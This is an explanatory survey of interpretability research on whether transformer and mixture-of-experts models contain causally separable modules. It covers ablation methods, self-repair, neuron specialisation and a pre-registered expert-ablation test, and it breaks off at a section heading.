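# Changing the architecture or training of transformers to make them modular, and whether the modules are causally separable

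## What a module is and what removing one can show

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. Ordinary training adjusts all of its weights (the numbers that set how strongly one part affects another) together, towards one aim, usually predicting the next piece of text. That aim doesn't reward the network for keeping arithmetic separate from French, or either of them separate from knowledge of viruses, so a model can handle all three well without handling each in its own place. Several research groups have tried to change this by altering the architecture or the training so that a chosen function ends up in a part that people can find, inspect and switch off. The general name for this property is modularity. Neuroscientists have argued about it for much longer than computer scientists, and both fields rely on the same rather blunt test of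 removing a part and seeing what breaks.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads move information between token positions, and then an MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward network) works on each position separately. The MLP contains many neurons, each of which takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to it. After the last layer, the model converts each vector into a score for every possible next token.

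What matters for modularity is how these pieces connect. As Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it, every head and every MLP reads from one running vector at each position, the residual stream, and adds its output back into it. ("Reads" and "writes" are the field's words for multiplying by one matrix on the way in and another on the way out.) In the notation of *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), lightly simplified, the stream after layer $\ell$ is

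$$h^{(\ell)} = h^{(0)} + \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} \sum_{c} \Delta h_c^{(\ell')}$$

where $h^{(0)}$ is the starting vector and $\Delta h_c^{(\ell')}$ is what component $c$ of layer $\ell'$ added. A component, here and below, is any part of the network that one can intervene on: a head, a neuron, a layer, even a single weight.

Contributions are hard to separate because the formula only adds them together. Ten heads in six layers can each raise the score for "Paris" a little, and a later component receives the total with no record of where it came from. Heads can still be separate in principle. Each works in a small subspace, often 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads can write to directions that do not overlap and never interact. But some sharing looks unavoidable, because a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues point out that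 by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the number of neurons that have written to the stream is a hundred times its number of dimensions.

### Structural and functional modularity

A network is structurally modular when its units form groups with many connections inside each group and few between them. It is functionally modular when each group does one job. People readily infer functional modularity from structural modularity because the two usually go together in human-designed machines.

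Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, built a toy network to see whether the slide is safe. It is a recurrent network (one that feeds its own state back into itself over several time steps) rather than a transformer, and it has two groups of 25 neurons. Each group sees one handwritten digit. Which digit the network should report depends on whether the two are both odd or both even, so each group needs only to recognise its own digit and pass the other a single bit. The experimenters then varied $p$, the fraction of possible connections between the groups that exist. A standard measure of structural modularity follows directly:

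$$Q = \frac{1-p}{2(1+p)}$$

$Q$ runs from 0 when every possible connection between the groups exists to 0.5 when there are none. The groups specialised only weakly even with $Q$ above 0.4, which usually counts as very modular, and specialisation rose sharply only near the maximum. In an earlier version with 100 neurons per group, Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, found that two of their three measures did not begin to rise until $Q$ passed 0.49, which corresponds to fewer than about 100 of the 10,000 possible links in each direction.

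A plausible reason is that a hundred links can carry far more than one bit, and nothing in the training discouraged a group from using the extra information. Besides wiring, specialisation depended on how correlated the two digits were and how large the groups were. It failed when the digits were strongly correlated, since knowing one then revealed much about the other. When both groups saw both digits, specialisation appeared mainly when each group was too small to process both digits by itself.

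In a transformer, the residual stream connects every component to every later one, so the structural boundaries between components are weak. Mixture-of-experts models have visible boundaries, because a router sends each token to a few of many parallel sub-networks, called experts. But *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) reports a pre-registered test in which most of the experts' apparent modularity disappeared under ablation.

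### What it means to remove a component

To ablate a component is to cancel its contribution. Researchers rarely delete anything; they run the model and overwrite the component's output with some other value. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, set out the common choices. If $A(x)$ is the component's output on input $x$, then

- zero ablation replaces $A(x)$ with 0;
- mean ablation replaces it with the average of $A$ over a reference set of inputs;
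- resample ablation replaces it with $A(x')$, the output on another input $x'$ drawn at random.

The choice of replacement value affects what an ablation can show. A head's output can be split into a constant average and a part that varies with the input. Mean ablation removes only the varying part, as the formal set-up in *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) shows, while zero ablation removes the constant as well. Later components were trained with that constant always present, so they may malfunction without it, even if the head carried no information about the task. Mean ablation can put the network in a state it never enters. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) repeats an example in which the joint activations of two neurons always lie on a circle, but their average is at the centre. Resampling gives realistic values, but they come from a different input.

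Li and Janson call the loss of information "deletion" and the harm from a misleading replacement "spoofing". To estimate how much of the damage is spoofing, they searched for the constant replacement that does the least damage and compared it with the usual methods. They tested this on a task in which GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, must finish a sentence with the right one of two names. For the median component, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation, so most of the damage measured by the usual methods came from the replacement value.

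The choice between zero and mean ablation may matter more in GPT-2 than in many other models. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the two methods across several models. The accuracy drops they produced correlated at 0.988 or higher in Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral, whose average activations are close to zero, but at only 0.541 in GPT-2, whose average activations often are not. This matters because much of the older literature relies on GPT-2.

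When the task allows it, taking the replacement activations from a matched prompt gives a more controlled test. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of running a model on "The Colosseum is in" while inserting activations saved from "The Louvre is in". The prompts differ in the landmark but share the same language and sentence type, so any effect on the output is due to the landmark.

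### Necessity, sufficiency and selectivity

A module is a component, or a group of components, that someone claims performs one function. It is necessary if the function fails without it, and sufficient if the function survives when researchers keep only the module and ablate the rest. Neither property implies the other, and neither rules out that the same components also perform other functions. For example, a computer's power supply is necessary for running a spreadsheet, but it isn't specific to spreadsheets because every other program needs it too.

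*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) identified the heads and whole MLP blocks that mattered most to each of six tasks in five ordinary language models. For most tasks, these sets passed a test of necessity, in that zeroing them hurt performance more than zeroing a random set of the same size and make-up. The paper also compared zeroing a task's own set with zeroing the sets for other tasks, a comparison that studies of this kind often omit. Zeroing the task's own set lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more, or 5.4 points more when a different method picked the components. With individual neurons as the units, these gaps were 29.4 and 26.8 points. The same models therefore look fairly modular when the units are neurons, but not when they are heads and MLP blocks.

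An ablation has an on-target effect, on the function the module supposedly performs, and off-target effects on everything else. Selectivity is how small the off-target effects are compared with the on-target one. A module is causally separable if removing or changing it has a large on-target effect and small off-target effects. What counts as small is a matter of choice (the mixture-of-experts test mentioned above set its limit using a ratio of one third).

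Neuroscientists look for a double dissociation rather than a single selective lesion. In a double dissociation, damage to one region impairs function A and spares B, while damage to another impairs B and spares A. This is good evidence of separable parts, but not proof. The review *Systemic neuropsychology* cites older work in which double dissociations arose in distributed networks that had no separable parts in any strong sense.

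Removing a component can selectively disrupt one function even when the component isn't specialised for that function. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) simulated the processor of an early games console, removed its 3,510 transistors one at a time, and checked whether each of three video games would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of 1,560 stopped every game. Removing any of the other 385 stopped some games but not others, and some of these removals stopped only *Donkey Kong*. By the definition above, each transistor in that last group looks like a *Donkey Kong* module. Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading", because the transistors implement simple operations such as addition, which aren't specific to any game. Selectivity always depends on which other functions were tested,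 and with only three games, a transistor can look specialised just because the other two happen not to use it.

### Two heads and a threshold

The opposite error, missing a part that matters, needs only a little arithmetic. Suppose a neuron in a late layer switches on when the residual stream's value along a certain direction exceeds 1, and the model gives a certain answer exactly when that neuron is on. Two earlier heads, A and B, each add 1.5 along that direction when the prompt calls for the answer, and 0 when it does not. Zero ablation on a prompt that calls for the answer gives:

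| Heads removed | Value in the stream | Neuron | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3.0 | on | given |
| A | 1.5 | on | given |
| B | 1.5 | on | given |
| A and B | 0 | off | lost |

Either head is enough on its own, so neither is necessary, but the network needs at least one of them. Removing components one at a time would therefore make it look as if both heads do nothing. If the neuron's threshold is raised to 2 and the heads are left unchanged, removing either head loses the answer, so each head is now necessary and no longer enough on its own. Whether a component is necessary depends on how the rest of the network uses its output, as well as on the component itself.

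The result also depends on the type of ablation. If the threshold is again 1 and half of all prompts call for the answer, each head's average output is 0.75. Mean-ablating both heads then leaves 1.5 in the stream on every prompt, so the neuron is always on. An experimenter who tests only prompts that call for the answer will see no damage, even though neither head now carries any information.

Heimersheim and Nanda treat the two thresholds as an OR gate and an AND gate. For the OR case, they propose reversing the experiment. The model runs on a prompt that does not call for the answer, with head A's output inserted from a prompt that does, and the neuron switches on. Another remedy is to remove components in combination, but the number of combinations grows quickly. The largest model in Li and Subramani's study has 1,188 heads and MLP blocks, which make about 705,000 pairs and far more triples.

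It is less clear how often real models behave like the OR gate. Mueller argues that single ablations systematically miss redundant causes, but concedes that nobody had yet shown the pure form, with both causes active at once, in a large language model. Contributions in these models usually add up, so removing any one of them has some visible effect. Researchers have documented a related effect, self-repair, in which later components partly compensate for the removal of an earlier one. Either pattern makes a capability harder to remove, because the module must also include the backup.

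### Three readings of a positive result

Suppose ablating the proposed module destroys its function and spares the other functions the experimenters tested. Three quite different things could still be true.

An ordinary model may already contain modules that are hard to find, which is called latent modularity. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) studied recurrent networks trained on 11 simple cognitive tasks. One type of network was thought to lack modules because most of its neurons take part in several tasks. For a pair of unrelated tasks, removing the neurons that seemed most specialised gave a double-dissociation score of 0.00. The researchers then looked for new coordinates, in which each axis mixes many neurons, and removed groups of those axes from the same networks. The score rose to 0.37 when they allowed only rotations and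 to 0.47 with a more flexible linear map. These scores call for some caution because the tasks guided the search for coordinates, but they come from ablations on data not used in the search.

Training may instead have created the module, which is trained-in modularity. In Béna and Goodman's two-group network, for example, the groups do not specialise when the connections between them are dense. Restricting those connections to almost none makes the groups specialise on the same task.

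The remaining possibility is a measurement artefact, in which the extraction or scoring method created a module that the model does not use. One popular method freezes all of a network's weights and then learns a mask, which selects a few per cent of them to keep so that the resulting sub-network performs some sub-task. This sub-network may not be a module that the model learned in training, because the mask search can itself learn the sub-task, even on an untrained network. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) describes earlier work in which masked sub-networks of random, untrained networks performed about as well as fully trained networks, a result that others extended to transformers. Béna and Goodman, who used masks in their 2021 experiments, checked for this and found that masks did substantially better on trained networks than on random ones. Without such a comparison,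 a good score for the masked network is hard to interpret.

What the result is useful for depends on which reading is right. A trained-in module is enough for a developer who wants to ship a model with a detachable store of virology knowledge, because the module is real and is in the model that people will use. The same result is of little use to an auditor who has to examine a model already in service. That model was never trained under the pressure that separated the functions, so finding clean modules in the new model is weak evidence that the old one has any. At most, it shows that a transformer can do those tasks in separated form. Likewise, the absence of clean modules in ordinary models is no reason to think that training cannot produce them. An artefact helps neither the developer nor the auditor, because the model was never using the part they propose to remove.

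## Ordinary dense transformers: self-repair and partial specialisation

A training method adds modularity only if it produces modules that ordinary training does not. The usual baseline is the dense transformer, which, unlike a mixture-of-experts model, uses all of its weights on every token. When parts of a dense model are ablated, the remaining parts often compensate. This self-repair makes the damage smaller than researchers expect, which suggests that removing one function cleanly may be difficult. Yet a large 2026 study found small sets of neurons in ordinary models that matter far more to one kind of task than to others.

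### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Self-repair was first observed in GPT-2 small. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how the model does the two-name task that Li and Janson later used. For example, if Mary and John go to a store and John gives someone a drink, the sentence should end with "Mary". The researchers measured the model's performance in logits, the raw scores it gives to possible next tokens. The logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John" averaged 3.56.

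Three heads, which Wang and colleagues called name movers, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Mean-ablating all three reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. The researchers called the eight most influential of these backup name movers. In the intact model, four of the eight already looked much like name movers. The other four varied, and some copied both names or the wrong one. Wang and colleagues guessed that the cause was dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each training step and so might favour networks with redundant parts.

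That guess did not last. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a language model that Google DeepMind had trained without any dropout, a 7-billion-parameter member of its Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They then ablated whole layers one at a time, using activations from other prompts, and compared two measures of a layer's importance:

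- The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the logit of the model's answer, with the output of every later layer held fixed.
- The total effect is how much that logit changes when the layer is ablated and the later layers are free to respond.

For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because an ablation can also disrupt later layers. When the researchers ablated attention layer 18, for instance, attention layer 20 contributed more. They named this the Hydra effect. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer, also lowered it less after the ablation. When a middle layer was ablated, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit, and they were roughly proportional to that layer's direct effect.

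McGrath and colleagues also sketched two toy circuits that could hide the effect of an ablation. In both, the output is $y = x + f$, where $x$ is the signal from the part that will be removed and $f$ comes from a later part. In the first circuit, $f$ always equals $-x$, so the output is zero whether or not $x$ is removed. In the second, $f$ is zero while $x$ is intact and takes on the normal value of $x$ when $x$ is removed. Removing $x$ leaves $y$ unchanged in both circuits, so an experimenter who only checks whether $y$ changes can't tell them apart. The difference matters for modularity because only the second circuit has a spare copy of the function.

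### Several partial causes

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, wanted to know whether self-repair happens on ordinary text, and when only a single head goes missing. They resample-ablated individual heads in several model families, including Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama, and concentrated on the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect. Their measure was

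$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If a head normally adds 0.5 to the correct logit, and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, then self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied widely. Even for a single head, the repair was negligible on some tokens, but on others it exceeded the original loss, so the model predicted better without the head.

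Some of this repair involves no later head or neuron at all. Just before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's overall size, a step known as layer normalisation. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves everything else in it slightly larger. If $S$ is the divisor before the ablation and $S'$ the divisor after it, and nothing else downstream responds, then

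$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5 of that, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is $+0.30$ and the second is $-0.51$, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. The 2% change in scale alone makes it look as if more than half of the head's contribution has been restored.

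Rushing and Nanda estimate the contribution of layer normalisation at around 30%, but they describe this figure in one place as a share of self-repair and in another as a share of the head's direct effect. They advise readers to treat it as directional.

Another part of the repair came from MLP neurons that partly erase what a head has written. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, then ablating the head removes both contributions, and the logit falls by only 0.3. A few neurons could account for much of this repair. Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons in each layer, yet for one of its heads, the strongest repairing neuron restored at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons responsible change from prompt to prompt. For one head in a small Pythia model, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairing neurons on more than 16% of tokens.

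Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was "unlikely to have a single clear mechanistic explanation", but they speculated about part of it. Several heads may be able to do the same job, and the first to do it leaves a signal in the residual stream that the job is done. Without that signal, a later head does it. In support of this, they found that GPT-2's backup heads start moving names when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. Some other kinds of head, such as those that copy information from the previous token, didn't seem to be repaired at all.

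### Ablation as a dose

In October 2026, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu of Lexsi Labs argued in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the earlier work had missed a simple rule. They wrote that deleting a component gives only a single data point. It can show that a later component has changed, but not whether that component switched on or was responding in proportion all along. They therefore changed the earlier component by varying amounts.

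The main task was to judge whether a statement is true or false, and each true statement was paired with a false one that differed in one attribute. The experiments used four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. In each model, one or two MLP neurons, termed the core, carried more than half of the verdict by the study's measure (52.7% to 56.6%). This is a high concentration, but the experiments did not check what else those neurons do.

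If a core neuron has activation $a$ on a statement and $a'$ on its twin, let $m$ be the midpoint of the two and $\Delta = a' - a$. The researchers set the neuron's activation to

$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta$$

and called $\lambda$ the dose. The name is slightly confusing, because a dose of $+1$ leaves the neuron alone. At 0, the neuron sits at the midpoint and favours neither answer. At $-1$, it has the activation that belongs to the twin, so it now argues for the wrong answer.

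Any ordinary ablation also has an equivalent dose. Replacing the activation with a value $v$ gives $\lambda = 2(m - v)/\Delta$. Suppose a neuron has activation 6 on a statement and 2 on its twin, so that $m = 4$ and $\Delta = -4$. Zero ablation then gives $\lambda = 2 \times 4/(-4) = -2$, which reverses the neuron's signal and doubles it rather than just erasing it. If the two activations are closer together, at 6 and 5, zero ablation gives a dose of $-11$. Mean ablation is gentler, but its dose also varies. If the neuron's average activation is 4, the dose is 0 for the first pair of statements and $-3$ for the second. An experimenter who ablates a neuron across a dataset is therefore giving each prompt a different dose, usually without knowing it.

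The next step was to see how later parts of the model responded. The researchers looked at individual neurons and at similarly small pieces of attention heads and MLP layers, which they called directions. For each direction $r$, they measured $E_r$, the amount by which the margin between the right and wrong verdicts shrinks when they replace $r$'s activation with its value on the twin. A positive $E_r$ means that the direction supports the right verdict, and a negative one means that it opposes it. For doses between $+1$ and $-1$, the results came close to a straight line:

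$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

Here $\text{own}_r$ is the part of the contribution that doesn't depend on the core, and $\gamma_r$ is how strongly the direction responds to the core's signal. The paper calls a direction with a negative $\gamma_r$ a counterweight, since it pushes against the core, and one with a positive $\gamma_r$ a relay, since it passes the core's signal on.

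For a late neuron in the Qwen model, the fit on true statements gives $\text{own} = -1.78$ and $\gamma = -1.16$. The law then predicts the following contributions, in logits:

| Dose $\lambda$ | State of the core | $\gamma\lambda$ | Predicted $E$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $+1$ | untouched | $-1.16$ | $-2.94$ |
| $+0.5$ | half as strong | $-0.58$ | $-2.36$ |
| $0$ | neutral | $0$ | $-1.78$ |
| $-0.5$ | half reversed | $+0.58$ | $-1.20$ |
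| $-1$ | fully reversed | $+1.16$ | $-0.62$ |

A later neuron's measured contribution to the right verdict rose from $-2.86$ logits with the core intact to $-0.50$ with the core reversed. The contribution is negative in every row, so the neuron always opposes the right verdict, and reversing the core only weakens that opposition. Someone who compared only the top and bottom rows might well mistake this increase for backup behaviour.

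The contribution of a backup that switches on would stay flat while the core was working and rise only after the core's signal dropped below some level, as in the second of McGrath and colleagues' toy circuits. Ahmad and colleagues instead found slopes even at mild doses. They conclude that the compensation is an opposition already present in the untouched model, and that an ablation merely releases it.

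They tested 81 directions, chosen in advance because their weights raise or lower the scores of words related to truth and falsity. Of these, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of the 68 were counterweights. They fitted each line at doses of $+1$, 0 and $-1$, then used it to predict new measurements at $+0.5$ and $-0.5$. The lines explained from 65% (in Mistral) to 91% (in Llama) of the variance in those new measurements.

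This is good evidence that the response is gradual, but weaker evidence that it is linear. Linear interpolation between neighbouring measurements predicted the new points better than the fitted lines did, so the true responses are somewhat curved. Most also depart from the line once the dose passes $-1$, where the zero ablations in the example above fall.

The same researchers then went back to GPT-2 and the name task. They applied doses to two of the three name movers and measured the ten heads of the published circuit that lie in later layers. Seven followed the law, all as counterweights, and five of those had been labelled as backups. The steepest slope, $-0.89$, belonged to a head that suppresses whichever name the model is about to output, and the next steepest was $-0.13$. Two other backup heads barely responded. The remaining head's response was curved, but it became straight when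 the researchers also controlled the suppressing head.

These results fit Rushing and Nanda's speculation better than one might expect. If a name mover leaves a signal that the job is done, and later heads copy less when that signal is stronger, those heads will have negative slopes. The disagreement over layer normalisation is also smaller than it looks. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the response to it in the cases they checked, but they swapped in an opposite signal, which may not shrink the residual stream the way a deletion does.

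The difference between a counterweight and a backup matters a lot when the aim is to remove a capability. Suppose a component adds 1 to a logit and a counterweight subtracts 0.7. Ablating the component lowers the logit by only 0.3, because the counterweight also stops subtracting, but 0.3 was the pair's entire net contribution and no hidden copy remains. With a true backup, the capability is still in the model, and removing it requires finding the backup.

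The law still allows spare capacity. A direction with $\text{own} = +0.5$ and $\gamma = -0.5$ contributes nothing in the untouched model and 0.5 when the core is neutral. It satisfies the law because it responds gradually, but in practice it is a backup. Something in GPT-2 must still produce the right name after the name movers are removed, since 95% of the logit difference survives.

The evidence comes from only one true-or-false task, with the answer read at a single token, and one circuit in GPT-2. The ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays comes from a hand-picked group of directions and is probably weak evidence about whole models. So the law explains some well-known cases of self-repair, but it doesn't yet replace Rushing and Nanda's conclusion about ordinary text. Whatever the mechanism, self-repair seems to result from how people train these models, and one later proposal claims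 to remove it by adding a prediction loss at every layer.

### Neurons that matter to one kind of task

Self-repair makes single components look less important than they are, but it doesn't show whether different functions use different components. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested this in six dense models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They used 46 tasks in four domains based on known networks in the human brain. Eight tasks tested language, 20 formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), nine reasoning about physical objects and nine reasoning about other people.

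Each task consisted of pairs of prompts with a small difference that changes the right answer, such as "132 - 129 =" and "130 - 129 =". To find the neurons that mattered, the researchers gave every MLP neuron a score:

$$\text{score}_i = \left(z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{alternative}}\right)\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}$$

where $z_i$ is the neuron's activation on each prompt and $L$ is the logit of the right answer minus that of the alternative. If a neuron's activation is 3 on the first prompt and 1 on the second, and $L$ rises by 0.2 for each unit of activation, its score is 0.4. That is an estimate of how much $L$ would fall if the neuron had its other value. For each task, the researchers kept the top 0.1% of neurons with positive scores, which came to between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model.

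Tasks in the same domain shared more of these neurons. The average overlap (neurons in both sets, as a share of neurons in either) was 12.9% within a domain and 3.0% across domains. When the researchers sorted the tasks into four clusters using only the overlaps, the clusters largely matched the four domains.

Overlap alone doesn't show that the neurons affect the model's performance, so the team also ablated neurons selected on one task while the model did a different task. They replaced each neuron's activation with its value on the second task's alternative prompt. Using a different task from the one used to select the neurons made the test harder. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they did not.

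Language was the most separate domain. Disrupting its neurons lowered scores by 20.4 points on other language tasks and by less than half a point on tasks in other domains. Social reasoning was the least separate, with drops of 7.9 and 2.0 points, and the difference was not statistically significant.

To test whether the method could have produced this pattern by itself, Han and colleagues ran the same procedure on GPT-2 small, which can do the language tasks but fails the reasoning ones. The procedure separated language from everything else, but did not clearly separate the three kinds of reasoning from each other. They also tried to recover the domains from the wording of the prompts, but none of the similarity measures they used did as well as the neurons.

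These controls are useful, but the second compares prompts and leaves out the answers. Many of the formal tasks have numerical answers, so a neuron that only helps output numbers could be counted as a formal-reasoning neuron. This may explain some of the sharing within domains.

The bigger worry is how little happens when the neurons are simply taken away. In the main experiment each neuron received the activation that goes with the wrong answer, which in Ahmad and colleagues' terms is a dose of $-1$. For one of the six models, Qwen2.5-32B, Han and colleagues also tried mean and zero ablation. The accuracy lost on other tasks in the same domain, in percentage points, was:

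| Domain | Value from the alternative prompt | Average value | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

When the replacement was the average or zero, accuracy on tasks from other domains dropped by only 0.6 or 0.7 points, so the neurons remained selective. But causal separability also requires a large effect on the target tasks, and a model that loses 6 to 8 points of accuracy on formal reasoning can still do most of it. The large drops in the first column show that these neurons can push the model towards a wrong answer, but not that the model depends on them for the right one.

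Selecting more neurons makes the effect larger but less selective. In the same Qwen model, going from the top 0.1% to the top 5% of neurons raised the drop within a domain from 18.3 to 43.0 points and the drop across domains from 2.0 to 16.6. These figures also come from the more damaging kind of replacement. Beyond the highest-scoring neurons, the domains increasingly overlap.

Ordinary training seems to give a transformer some specialisation, at least at the level of neurons. This agrees with Li and Subramani's finding that neurons are much more task-specific than heads or MLP blocks. But ordinary training doesn't seem to produce a part whose removal takes away most of a capability. The drops under mean and zero ablation may be small because the rest of the capability is spread thinly over many other neurons, or because later layers compensate for the lost ones. Han and colleagues did not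 compare direct with total effects, so their data can't separate the two explanations. Which explanation is right matters for designing modular models, because training that concentrates a function in one place would address the spreading but might not prevent later layers from compensating.

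## Ordinary mixture-of-experts models under a pre-registered ablation test

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model seems to offer some of that concentration even though it wasn't designed to. Developers adopted the design to save computation, because the model can hold many more weights than it uses on any one token. The design also divides each MLP block into experts, and anyone who runs the model can record which experts processed which tokens.

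### Experts and the router

The experts in an MoE layer are small MLPs that take the place of one large one, and the router passes each token to the few that it scores highest. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, give the usual form, in which the router is just a matrix $P$ with one row per expert. For a token with vector $h$, the scores are $g = Ph$. If $S$ is the set of the $k$ experts with the highest scores, the layer adds

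$$y = \sum_{e \in S} s_e\,F_e(h), \qquad s_e = \frac{\exp(g_e)}{\sum_{j \in S}\exp(g_j)}$$

to the residual stream, where $F_e$ is expert $e$ and $s_e$ is its weight. (Some models compute the weights a little differently.)

Suppose a layer has four experts with scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and $-1.0$, and $k$ is 2. The first two experts run, with weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If an experimenter masks the first expert by setting its score to $-\infty$, the router picks the second and third instead, with weights of 0.62 and 0.38. Because another expert replaces the masked one, the masked expert can look less important than it would if the experimenter had zeroed its output without replacing it.

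In Command A+, the main model in this section, the router picks 8 of 128 experts. If it sent Arabic to one set of experts and Python to a separate set, removing the Arabic experts should leave the model's Python ability intact, and vice versa, because neither kind of text would use the other's weights. Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, found what looks like such a division in four models. They measured how much more often the router chose each expert on a given language, or on maths or medical text, than on general text. No expert's rate was 30 or more percentage points above its rate on general text for both a language and a subject.

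Few experts pass such a high threshold, which alone makes overlap less likely. The counts also show only which experts received the tokens. When Bandarkar and colleagues switched experts off, performance never improved. Suppressing many of the language experts in the middle layers did little harm, but doing the same in the early and late layers caused a large drop in performance.

### Six families of experts in Command A+

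*How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (Tony Salomone, Deep Gandhi and Ali Asaria, June 2026) tests whether groups of experts like these are causally separable in Command A+, an openly available model from Cohere. The model has 218 billion parameters, of which 25 billion are active on any one token. Each MoE layer has 128 experts that the router chooses from, plus a shared expert that processes every token.

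The researchers first ran labelled text through the model and recorded the router's choices. For each of six functions (maths, code, general reasoning, Arabic, Chinese and Spanish), they took the 16 experts with the highest lift, a measure of how much more strongly the router favours an expert on one kind of text than on the others. They fixed these six families, and the function they expected each to serve, before ablating anything, because someone who saw the damage first could probably find a set among the 128 experts to support almost any claim.

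They then masked one family at a time, in every layer, and measured how much worse the model predicted each kind of text. Masking the Arabic family raised the loss on Arabic text by 1.80 nats, which means that the probability the model gave the correct token fell, on a geometric average, to about a sixth of its former value.

Since masking any 16 experts does some harm, they also masked about ten random sets of 16. A family counted as a module only if it met two conditions:

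- its effect on its own function exceeded the mean of the random sets by more than two standard deviations;
- its worst effect on any other function was at most one third of its effect on its own.

The study fixed the one-third ratio in advance too. The results on the main test data, in nats, were:

| Family | Effect on own function | Random-set limit | Worst off-target effect | One third of own effect | Verdict |
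|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) | 0.60 | passes |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) | 0.43 | passes by 0.002 |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) | 0.21 | fails |
| Maths | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general) | 0.12 | passes |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (maths) | 0.16 | fails by 0.009 |
| General | 0.10 | 0.19 | – | – | fails |

Three of the six families pass, but Spanish and code fall on opposite sides of the threshold by less than 0.01 nats. The researchers therefore added a stricter rule that allows for sampling error. They computed a 95% interval for each effect by resampling the test items (the bootstrap). The rule required the low end of the on-target interval to exceed the effect of the random sets, and the high end of the worst off-target interval to be below one third of that low end.

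Arabic is the only one of the six families that still passes. Its on-target interval starts at 1.73, so the limit is 0.58, well above 0.43. The Spanish on-target interval starts at 1.23, so the limit is 0.41, and the off-target estimate alone, 0.43, exceeds it. For maths, the limit is 0.11 and the off-target estimate is only 0.08, so maths must have failed because its off-target interval extended above 0.11.

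If a family fails the stricter rule, the data can't rule out that it is entangled with other functions, but they don't show that it is. With 80 to 150 test items per function, the maths family could be a fairly clean module that needed a larger sample to pass.

The rule may also understate how separable Spanish is, because it uses raw off-target effects without allowing for the harm that masking any 16 experts would do. Masking the Spanish family raised the loss on Arabic text by 0.43 nats, but by the study's own estimate, masking a random set could raise it by up to 0.64. The apparent spillover may therefore only reflect how much Arabic text suffers when the model loses any 16 experts. The evidence for real spillover is slightly stronger for code, because masking its family raised the loss on maths by 0.17 nats, above the random-set limit of 0.15.

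Two other features of the design affect how reliable the count is. The table compares languages only with languages and capabilities only with capabilities, so the Arabic family's 0.43 leaves out any harm to maths or code. The families also seem to consist of the same 16 expert numbers in every layer. The paper lists the two experts that the Spanish and Arabic families share as numbers 30 and 86, without naming a layer. Expert 30 in one layer has no built-in connection with expert 30 in the next. If the families do use the same numbers in every layer, each probably includes many experts that have little to do with its function, and choosing experts layer by layer might reveal modules that this test missed.

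### How the verdicts change with the measurement

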